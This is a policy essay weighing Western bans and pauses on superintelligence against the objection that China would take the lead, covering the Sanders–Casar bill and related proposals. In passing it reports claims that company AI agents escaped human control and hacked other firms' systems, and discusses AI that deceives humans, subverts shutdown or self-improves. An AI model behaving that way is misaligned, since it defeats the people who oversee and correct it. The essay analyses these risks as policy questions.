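# The case for Western AI prohibitions before any agreement with China

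## What a domestic prohibition would do, and the objection about China

A domestic prohibition on artificial intelligence is a national law that forbids developing or deploying a class of AI systems. Legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Some supporters want the West (here the United States and the allied countries that host AI laboratories or control parts of the chip supply) to adopt such laws before China agrees to an equivalent. Critics reply that this would give China the lead in a technology with large military and economic uses.

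The disagreement surfaced on 23 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the main American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. China's president, Xi Jinping, was due at the White House that week. Joey Cappelletti's Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, cited one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions, that the United States would slow down while China carried on. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now". Casar told reporters the same day that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an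 international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Sanders's answer does not resolve the dispute, which is about the time between an American ban and a treaty with China. His bill does not require China's agreement, so American companies could stop before Chinese companies do, perhaps long before.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One example is Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, on the day Sanders first announced his bill. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run such systems. Training a system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and lawmakers use that number as a rough measure of how powerful the system is likely to be.

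Superintelligence remains theoretical, but the word is now used in two senses in Washington. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that American government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His term covers all AI, including the chatbots people already have on their phones, while the bills use the word only for the theoretical kind.

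The worry behind the bills is loss of control. Developers train a frontier system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test the result. If a system pursued something its developers had not intended, and was better than they were at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Supporters particularly fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced AI systems without human input, because capabilities could then advance faster than any attempt to check them. The sponsors also point to incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their developers' restrictions. Some people inside the laboratories share the fear. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was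 an existential catastrophe.

### Three kinds of limit

Public debate often runs together three different measures: a ban on superintelligence, a pause on training, and a moratorium on data centres.

A ban on superintelligence would forbid a kind of system that nobody has yet shown to exist, so it might not stop any product on the day it took effect. Current chatbots would stay in use, and most of the research that leads towards superintelligence would continue. It would be hard to know which systems the ban covered, because a developer may not learn what a model can do until after training it. By then, if the fear is justified, the dangerous system already exists. A ban would therefore also need a way to identify in advance which projects are likely to produce a forbidden system.

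A pause acts earlier, halting development above a stated threshold until a stated condition is met. The best-known example is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. If the threshold is an amount of compute, a regulator can check it from the size of a planned training run, without first determining what the finished system will be able to do. But compute is an inaccurate measure of capability, because developers who learn to get more out of each operation can build a stronger system under the same threshold. A pause of this sort does not restrict smaller models, and it need not affect models already on sale.

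A moratorium on building data centres acts earlier, by limiting the supply of compute. It does not ban any model or training run, so companies could keep building stronger systems in the data centres they already own until their plans outgrew their capacity. Data centres and current models are both precursors to superintelligence, meaning that somebody would need them to build it but they also have ordinary uses. A limit on precursors takes effect sooner than a limit on superintelligence itself, but for the same reason it is more burdensome, since it also restricts work that nobody considers dangerous.

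### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill combines the first two of these measures, a permanent ban and a temporary pause, and adds a federal department to administer both. Sanders announced it on 3 September, three weeks before introducing it. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

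The definition of superintelligence narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September the wording had become an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and on the day of the announcement OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough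 to qualify. If he had been right, the earlier wording could have outlawed a product already on the market.

Both versions contain a second test that doesn't depend on breadth. A system also counts as superintelligence if it is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, which the sponsors take to include overthrowing the federal government. A system could be mediocre at most human tasks and still meet this test if it were good enough at, say, designing pathogens and getting them released.

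In a broadcast interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described the target as AI so powerful that it goes beyond people's ability to control it or turn it off. The sponsors' wording of the bill is broader and would outlaw a system that outperformed people in most domains, even if its makers could show that they controlled it perfectly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, have backed a prohibition that would lapse once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The bill's ban is permanent unless Congress passes another law to lift it.

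The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but show what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". (The phrase refers to a model's abilities, so it is narrower than "precursor" as defined above.) Roll Call lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar said on the press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, and it seems to do so through the last of these.

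Accounts differ on what the law would do about such systems. Roll Call describes a ban on them. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the official section-by-section summary describes self-modification as a warning sign. According to the sponsors' press release, the new department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. That would require repairing a system, whereas Roll Call's version would prohibit having it at all. The difference matters because a ban on every system able to deceive humans, if a court read it literally, could reach models in use today.

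The pause would begin at once. The bill defines the advanced AI systems it covers as those trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Stan also gives the 10^25 figure. A single chip running continuously at a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. Only an organisation with access to a large data centre is likely to reach the threshold.

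While the pause lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train a finished model) a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Existing services could stay up, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* tells users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. But a company apparently could not change a released model that was above the threshold. Read literally, the rule would even prevent a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw, unless the final text or the department made an exception.

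The published descriptions give the pause no fixed length. It would end when the government had fully staffed the new Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had set its safety rules. Creating a cabinet department takes time, and the president nominates its secretary, so the length of the pause would depend heavily on who was president. A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and writing lenient rules, but would prolong it by neglecting to staff the department.

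After the pause, the largest systems would be subject to something close to licensing. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and obtain approval before public release. The department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it. A scientific advisory board would guide the department.

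Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. According to The Standard, others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also promise a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which appears to mean losing the authorisation to operate. The state could also seize the intellectual property and assets involved.

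China's only role in the bill is as a party to future diplomacy. The new department would have to work with the State Department to seek, though not necessarily secure, international agreements against superintelligence. American policy would be to use allied coordination and export controls to prevent anyone in the world from building it. Neither the sponsors' summaries nor the press accounts mention a provision that would suspend the ban if China refused or delay the pause until China agreed. The events that would end the pause are all domestic. As described in these sources, the bill is a clear case of acting first, meaning it would adopt a prohibition or pause before China has accepted an equivalent.

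The bill is not close to becoming law. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee after the November 2026 midterms. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats had captured both chambers, and the sponsors had said beforehand that the bill should be a top priority if that happened. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers in the House, has since called for a pause and a ban on "day 1".

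A Democratic majority would improve the bill's chances, but they would still not be good. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Landes doubts that all Democrats would vote for a bill with 20-year prison terms, and notes that even a majority would face procedural hurdles in the Senate. President Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, and he could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

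In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a parallel bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill without government backing, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders had already tried the third kind of limit. On 25 March 2026, working with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, he introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill was meant to allow time for strong federal rules on AI, according to Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

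The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. Facilities already in operation could keep running as they are. The bill's definition of an AI data centre covers any connected site under common ownership or control that developers use to build or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site with more than 20 megawatts of power capacity if the equipment can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.

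The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and had expressly terminated it. The laws would have to require federal reviewers to approve AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, worsening climate change or taking public subsidies, and give nearby communities the power to refuse them. Most of these conditions have little to do with losing control of AI, and public support for such limits seems to have little to do with it either. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November midterms, including about 33 restrictive measures that passed, and attributes the votes mainly to concerns about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

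The superintelligence bill only directs the government to seek agreements, while S. 4214 would forbid exporting chips, computers and networking equipment to any country without comparable laws if they were for use in AI data centres or for training or deploying AI at scale. The ban would cover China and nearly every American ally, since few if any governments have laws that meet the bill's requirements on jobs, electricity prices and community consent. The halt at home would apply whatever other countries did.

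The bill's findings quote industry leaders in support of "reasonable pauses", including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries also slowed. Both men had endorsed a conditional limit, one that takes effect or stays in effect only if other countries adopt it, but the bill's moratorium has no such condition.

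### The objection

Their condition reflects the most common worry about domestic limits. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a Washington think tank, wrote in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?* (2025) that building superintelligence is risky and that letting China build it first is even riskier.

The objection is that an American statute binds people and companies within reach of American courts, and Chinese laboratories are mostly outside that reach. The statute would not by itself give them a reason to stop. If they kept going, they would eventually build the systems that the Americans had given up. The United States would then have surrendered its lead and would face those systems in the hands of a rival.

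The objection about China combines two complaints, and Landes states both when he warns that a pause without a parallel international agreement could cede ground to adversaries "without reducing the underlying risk". The first is about power, and how persuasive people find it will depend on how much they care whether America or China comes out ahead. The second is about safety, and it applies even to someone who is indifferent to that contest. If nobody could control a superintelligence, a law that stops one country from building it protects nobody from one built by another country.

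## The case for acting before China agrees

People who want to act before China agrees dispute that a ban at home is worth little unless Chinese laboratories stop too. They argue that the most immediate danger comes from laboratories within reach of American law, and that no country gains by building a machine nobody can control. They also argue that an American halt would slow China, because Chinese developers depend on American progress, and that China would take an offer more seriously from a government that had already restrained its own companies.

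These four arguments rest on different premises, and few people make all of them. Greg Casar, the House sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes closest.

### Who wants to act first

Most campaigners for a pause do not hold this view. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Alexander, 2026) is an imaginary dialogue in which one character keeps proposing a treaty with China and the other keeps denouncing a unilateral pause. The supporter protests that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and asks the opponent to name someone who does. The supporter cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, who wrote that he did not want any one country to stop alone and fall behind. Yudkowsky wanted enough major powers to say they were willing to stop that none of them would be at a disadvantage. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, described a sequence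 in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

The position of PauseAI, a volunteer network that organises protests in many countries, is harder to classify. In response to a question about China, PauseAI's *FAQ* says the group is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. But its formal proposal (PauseAI, 2024) says that "individual countries can and should implement this measure right now". The measure was a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, including any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders–Casar bill.

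The next paragraph of the proposal qualifies that sentence. According to the proposal, nobody could expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for a long time while others carried on, so the pause had to be global. PauseAI (2026) kept this reservation in a revised version. The two statements are compatible if the reservation applies only to pausing "for a long time". On that reading, a country should stop now, but it probably won't stay stopped by itself. PauseAI therefore endorses acting first as a beginning, while putting its effort into a movement for a global pause.

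Since Alexander published his dialogue in March 2026, Casar has provided the name that Alexander's character asked for. In September Casar spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Leading in diplomacy, he said, "does not mean waiting around for an international agreement on dangerous AI", according to Common Dreams (2026). At a Politico conference the same month he also called for a pause together with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported. Bernie Sanders told the assembly that "none of this can just happen in the United States alone" and urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty. Both sponsors see a treaty as necessary, but neither makes the American law conditional on one.

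ControlAI, the British group behind the bill in Parliament, supports unilateral national bans only on superintelligence itself. Leahy and Alfour set out this position in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, where they oppose unilateral limits on precursors such as data centres. They also think a national ban is not enough, because a plan that leaves adversaries free to build superintelligence cannot prevent it.

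### The nearest danger is at home

If American laboratories are closest to building superintelligence, an American law would apply to the people most likely to build it first. In 2024, PauseAI singled out the United States because it was home to virtually all the leading AI companies, and even suggested that California could act by itself.

The sponsors of the American bill make their case by citing recent incidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and hacked into other firms' systems. It adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover one of the breaches, and that each company had at some point committed to stop or delay its work if its systems outran its safeguards. On this account, the bill would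 require American companies to do what they had once offered to do voluntarily.

The argument works only if Western laboratories are on course to build superintelligence first, the law would stop them, and the delay would be worth having. The delay could be short. Suppose that without a law an American laboratory would build superintelligence in 24 months, and a Chinese one eight months later. If the Chinese laboratory kept to its schedule, an effective American ban would delay superintelligence by eight months. Researchers could use those months to work on control, and governments could use them to negotiate, but the ban alone would not prevent the outcome its supporters fear.

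The law might also fail to stop the companies it was aimed at. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is sympathetic to national limits, but he concedes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers can generally get around a local prohibition by moving. He therefore counts superintelligence among the things that countries have to prohibit together. Leahy and Alfour make a similar point about data centres, which American companies could build in the United Arab Emirates or even in China.

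Aguirre's partial answer is that the necessary hardware is hard to obtain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Makers could design chips to shut down outside an approved location or when a licence expired. A laboratory that left California would still need hardware from companies under Western jurisdiction. The argument is therefore stronger for the West acting together than for the United States acting alone, and it depends on governments controlling chips as well as laboratories.

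Aguirre wants every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to set a hard limit on the computation behind any model's output, starting at 10^27 operations. That is a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and was more than any developer had used when he wrote. A country with this limit could let its laboratories continue much of the work the bill would pause.

### No country gains from a machine it cannot control

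The self-interest argument comes closest to answering the objection about China directly, because it treats a ban as a way for a country to protect itself. Casar compares superintelligence to a plane that does not respond to its pilot. A government would ground such a plane without first asking whether China intended to do the same.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and another founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the same argument at greater length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to proposals that democracies should race ahead of China and use their lead to secure a favourable settlement. He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finishing line. Casar describes the two countries as being in a car speeding towards a cliff, where the winner goes over the edge.

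The argument has three premises:

- Whoever builds superintelligence will be unable to control it.
- An uncontrolled superintelligence would be as disastrous for the country that built it as for any other.
- A government can stop its own laboratories at a cost smaller than that of the disaster.

None of these premises is about Chinese behaviour. If they are all true, the United States should refuse to build superintelligence whether or not China does. A Chinese superintelligence would still be a catastrophe, but building an American one would not help and might make the catastrophe happen sooner. Aguirre's version of the second premise should matter to governments. He argues that if humanity lost control to AI, the American government would lose control of the United States and the Communist Party would lose control of China. Leahy and Alfour likewise justify a unilateral ban by arguing that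 an uncontrollable system able to stage a coup threatens American national security as well as the rest of the world.

Most of the disagreement is over the first premise, and its supporters hold it in different forms. Leahy and Alfour assert that superintelligence is uncontrollable without giving reasons, but Aguirre argues for it. He compares the problem to running a company whose employees all work a hundred times faster than the boss, on work too complex for the boss to understand. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller needs roughly as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways of varying. He thinks the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but admits that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. He hopes that some very different design might have provable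 safety properties.

Tegmark's case rests on a weaker claim, that developers will probably build artificial general intelligence before anyone knows how to control it. This leaves open the possibility that someone will learn how later. He therefore proposes a process like drug approval, in which developers would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before deploying such a system. Because the danger is so great, the rules would also cover development. A temporary or conditional prohibition is enough if control is only unsolved for now. The permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill makes more sense if control is impossible, or so far off that Congress should have to vote again before anyone tries to build such a system.

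The difference also affects how independent of China the argument is. In an example with invented values, a world in which nobody builds superintelligence scores 0, and a loss of control scores −100. A country that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it gains 20, while its rival loses 20. Both countries have the same chance of keeping control, and only the first superintelligence matters.

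| Chance that the builder keeps control | Expected result if America builds first | Expected result if America refrains and China certainly builds | America does better to refrain if China's chance of building is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −100 | −100 | 100% |
| 10% | −88 | −92 | 96% |
| 50% | −40 | −60 | 67% |

If control is impossible, America never loses by refraining, even when China is certain to go ahead. With a one-in-ten chance of control, refraining is still better unless China is almost certain to build. With an even chance of control, America has to judge China's intentions. So the argument doesn't require Chinese reciprocity if control is impossible, but it requires some confidence in Chinese restraint as control begins to look achievable.

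The table leaves out two things that could change these figures. Refraining would probably postpone a disaster, which has value in itself and strengthens the case for a ban. The case is weaker if, as some people think, a superintelligence controlled by an authoritarian government would be nearly as bad as one that nobody controls. A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay called this comparison the crux of his dispute with those who want democracies to race. If the rival's victory also scored −100, the last column would show 88 per cent for a one-in-ten chance of control and 40 per cent for even odds.

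Someone who rejects the first premise altogether has no reason to accept the conclusion. President Trump called warnings of catastrophic risk from AI a "hoax", according to MeriTalk, and said that restrictions would benefit China. His claim about China is much easier to believe if the risk isn't real.

If superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, America gives up very little leverage by banning it outright instead of offering the ban in exchange for a Chinese one. Threatening to build superintelligence unless China stops would be threatening to harm itself, which would do little to persuade a Chinese government that understood this. Useful things such as data centres and current models are different, because a rival might have made concessions in return for a country giving them up.

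However, opposing a race does not commit anyone to stopping alone. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, but it recommends international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, similarly argued that cooperating with China would serve the American national interest better than an adversarial strategy. Someone could accept both arguments and still want to negotiate before legislating.

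Aguirre and Tegmark expect China's government to act from the same self-interest. Aguirre wants at least the United States and China to decide independently not to build superintelligence, and only then to make an agreement, with verification, so that each can be sure the other is keeping to its decision. He notes that armies have chosen not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though the technology is probably within reach. Attempts to stop major powers from developing something they strongly wanted, by contrast, have a poor record. He sees the treaty as protecting a decision both sides have already made, so it matters less which country legislates first.

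### Stopping the leader slows the follower

Casar told the Politico conference that a pause on the most extreme American development would "actually slow China down as well", because Chinese models "currently get trained on American models". He said at the Pro-Human Assembly that export controls could further restrict the spread of dangerous systems.

He seems to have had distillation in mind, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is usually much cheaper than working out how to produce them from scratch. Distillation is one form of diffusion, the progress a follower makes by using the leader's published work, products, staff or leaks. Leahy and Alfour, arguing against deregulation, list several others: American companies publish key techniques, protect their systems poorly, and train employees who later join Chinese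 firms.

The argument works only if diffusion accounts for a large part of Chinese progress, an American halt cuts it off, and Chinese laboratories cannot quickly replace it with their own work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports a moderate version. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, and concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. It argues that this strengthens the case that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. But it analyzes limits on companies' inputs and methods, and longer testing before release, and a complete halt would go further than either.

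The Sanders–Casar bill would leave existing services running, so during a halt Chinese developers who can reach them could keep distilling American models. American work would help China reach the point where America stopped, but Chinese laboratories would have to make any further advances themselves. China could slow down, as Casar claims it would, and still eventually take the lead.

Even if Chinese laboratories depend on American publications, products and leaks, that does not by itself favour a ban. America could instead require better security, restrict access to its strongest models and publish less, while its own laboratories carried on. If this worked, it would slow China and widen the American lead, which would suit someone who wants to win the race. Someone who prefers a halt must think either that the leaks are too hard to stop or that American development is dangerous in itself.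 Casar thinks the second, because of the argument about the nearest danger.

The spread of AI discoveries between countries weakens the case for racing. If much of what American laboratories discover soon reaches China, each American advance also brings China closer to superintelligence, and the United States cannot count on keeping its lead.

### Restraint makes an offer believable

Casar also argued to the Pro-Human Assembly that adopting guardrails at once, without waiting for China, was "the best way to show we are serious" about reaching an agreement.

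If a government proposes a mutual halt while its own companies race ahead, the other side has reason to suspect that the government wants to slow its rival, or to keep talking until it has won. A statement of good intentions does little to ease that suspicion, because a dishonest government could make it just as easily. A costly signal would do more. This is an action so expensive or hard to reverse that a state would take it only if it were sincere. A law that stops the country's most valuable companies from developing new models, and threatens their executives with prison, would clearly be expensive.

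The argument assumes that China would want an agreement if it trusted America to keep one, and that distrust is one of the main obstacles. It also assumes that China would not simply take advantage of an American halt and carry on. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, attacked this last assumption at the same Politico conference. He called the idea that China would admire American altruism and follow suit "extremely naive and extremely dangerous". His objection applies to the argument about negotiation but not to the self-interest argument, which does not depend on altruism.

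Casar's historical model is the control of nuclear weapons. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, he says the United States first made rules against terrorists, individuals or corporations developing nuclear arms at home, then engaged in "aggressive diplomacy with allies and adversaries". That order supports his argument, but the rules restrained private parties while the American government went on building its own arsenal. They show that a country can forbid its companies to make a dangerous technology before it has a treaty, but not that giving up the technology persuades an adversary to negotiate.

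The bill's export controls make the signal harder to interpret. They would stop hardware and knowledge that could help build superintelligence from leaving the country, and Chinese officials might see them as an attempt to hold China back. An American negotiator could reply that a country which has banned superintelligence at home is only asking others to follow the same rule. A government whose own laboratories were still trying to build superintelligence would not have as good a reply.

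Tegmark describes a more ordinary route from national law to international agreement. Countries set their own safety standards for medicines and aircraft, and their regulators then found it useful to harmonise them, partly because this made exporting easier. He expects the same to happen with AI. Once the United States and China had each prohibited uncontrollable systems, both would want to stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules, and they could jointly press those countries to strengthen them. On this route, an American law would prepare for an agreement even if Beijing did not see it as a gesture, although China would still have to adopt its own standards.

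### If one of the arguments fails

If China ignores American restraint completely, the argument about negotiation fails, but the other arguments do not depend on China's response. American laboratories would still have been the nearest danger, Chinese developers would have lost a source of new models to learn from, and the United States would have avoided building something it could not control. Someone can therefore agree with Guthrie about China and still vote for the ban.

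If American laboratories turn out not to be ahead, the argument about the nearest danger weakens. The slowdown argument also weakens, since rivals cannot depend on a lead that American laboratories do not have. The self-interest argument is unaffected, because a country that is level or behind has the same reason not to build something that would destroy it.

If China is well behind but does not rely on American work, an American ban would gain only the time China needs to close the existing gap, because it would not slow China down. But the ban might be a more persuasive signal, because America would visibly be giving up ground. This puts Casar's two claims about China in some tension. The more a pause also slows China, the less ground America loses, and the less the pause proves about American intentions. Beijing might even see it as a way of depriving Chinese developers of models to copy.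 The two claims can both be true, since the pause would still cost American companies revenue, but each is most convincing in circumstances that weaken the other.

The premise about control matters most. If the country that builds superintelligence could control it, the self-interest argument would fail, and American laboratories' lead would look more like an asset than a danger. Diffusion might still happen, but it would be a reason to protect American secrets. Negotiation would also become harder, because each side could gain by cheating. Aguirre recognises this possibility when he writes that a controlled superintelligence would threaten any adversary slower to develop one. He takes it as a further reason for an agreement, since no government could safely let its rival build such a thing, but it is a much weaker reason for stopping alone.

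The arguments also support different laws. The self-interest argument supports a ban on superintelligence, which may require little sacrifice today because nobody has built one. It supports a pause on weaker systems only if developers might build superintelligence without realizing it, or could not be trusted to stop in time. The slowdown argument depends almost entirely on the pause, because Chinese developers learn from models that already exist. A ban on superintelligence alone would not deprive them of anything until American laboratories came close to building it.

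## The case that acting alone hands China the advantage

Opponents of acting first disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think campaigners have invented or inflated the danger. Others fear losing control of superintelligence as much as Casar does, but think this is more likely to happen if America halts and China does not.

In September President Trump was the most prominent denier of AI risk. "The robots will not be taking over", he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who took the phone call on stage at a Los Angeles conference, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Trump had softened a little by the Friday after the midterms, when Ross Douthat interviewed him for *60 Minutes* (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He said he didn't mind guardrails, so long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian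 Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. When Douthat mentioned that some industry leaders see a 10 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity, Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway, that the risk was less real than people said, and that the Justice Department could manage it, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes a milder view. In a statement on the day Sanders announced his bill, ITIF (2026) granted that advanced AI raises "real questions" but called many of the worst risks speculative. Anthropic, by contrast, takes the danger seriously and still wants America to stay well ahead. *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. Several of them also wanted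 America to stay well ahead, and the participants could not agree on whether a pause would make things better or worse.

### China keeps working and takes the lead

"Whoever wins AI, wins", Trump wrote on 14 September, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026). If he is right, a country that stops while its rival continues loses far more than a market. ITIF supplies the other premise, that China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does. Trump and his advisers also worry about a Chinese promise. China might agree to restrain itself, break its word and use the time to overtake America, as the NPR correspondent Emily Feng describes their thinking in a broadcast by Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*

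Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the most detailed picture of what losing the lead could involve. The policy paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and the balance of power. In the good scenario, Washington has tightened export controls and disrupted the distillation of American models. American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the United States can use that lead to press Beijing on AI rules and trade.

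In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese laboratories smuggle in American chips, rent others in foreign data centres and train on the outputs of American models, so they are only a few months behind. Their systems are slightly worse, but Chinese companies and the state adopt them faster. The Chinese military breaks into infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the developing world.

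Anthropic wrote the paper to argue for export controls, and neither scenario includes an American halt. The company sells frontier models, so it also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors. In the bad scenario, American laboratories work at full speed and still lead by only a few months. If that gap is already so harmful, opponents can reasonably say that falling behind would be worse. If Chinese laboratories kept up their pace, America could stop for roughly one or two years in the good scenario before they caught up, but only a few months in the bad one.

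Casar replies that a pause would slow China too, because Chinese developers train on American models. Anthropic's account partly supports him, since it attributes how close China is to distillation and evaded controls as well as to talented researchers. But even if he is right, pausing alone would still mean losing ground to China, though less of it and later.

Another reply is that China may not want to build what America would be giving up. Feng points out that Chinese planning documents show a desire to develop and apply AI as fast as possible, but that building a model that could destroy humanity is arguably not in China's interest. This may be a good answer for superintelligence, but it is a poor one for the weaker systems covered by the pause, because China openly wants those.

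Trump has reversed decisions that would have limited sales of advanced chips to China, and Feng sees a tension between trying to beat a rival and selling it the hardware it needs to win. That is a fair criticism of the administration, but someone who opposes both the chip sales and the pause can consistently argue that acting alone hands China the advantage.

### A closer race leaves less room for caution

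Some people who want a treaty object on safety grounds to stopping alone. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can delay a release to investigate something strange in a model's behaviour. If its rival is a few weeks behind, it may lose first place by delaying. On this view, a country that pauses early uses up its lead before reaching the systems for which it most needs the extra time.

If America is 12 months ahead and pauses for nine while China continues at its usual speed, America resumes with a three-month lead. When its laboratories later come close to building a dangerous system, they will have only three months to check it before China reaches the same point, instead of the 12 they would have had without the pause.

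Nine months of pause early and three late add up to 12, so the total delay is the same in both cases. The early pause uses some of that time sooner rather than wasting it, so opponents must show that a month of pausing is worth more later. *Pause For Thought* argues that it is, because research on controlling AI goes better when researchers have more advanced systems to experiment on. This implies that the best time to pause is just before dangerous AI arrives, and that the pause should be slightly shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up.

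If China moved at half speed during the nine-month American pause, America would lose only four and a half months of its lead. But China's dependence on American work would also limit the loss from a later pause, as long as that dependence lasted. Casar's claim about Chinese developers therefore supports pausing at some point, but not necessarily now.

An early pause could also make the eventual restart more dangerous. Chips would keep improving while training stopped, so laboratories might make one large jump when the pause ended instead of several small ones they could study along the way. Nora Belrose, a participant in the 2023 debate, expected that political pressure would end a pause all at once as other countries caught up. A government that had planned to resume gradually might no longer have time to do so.

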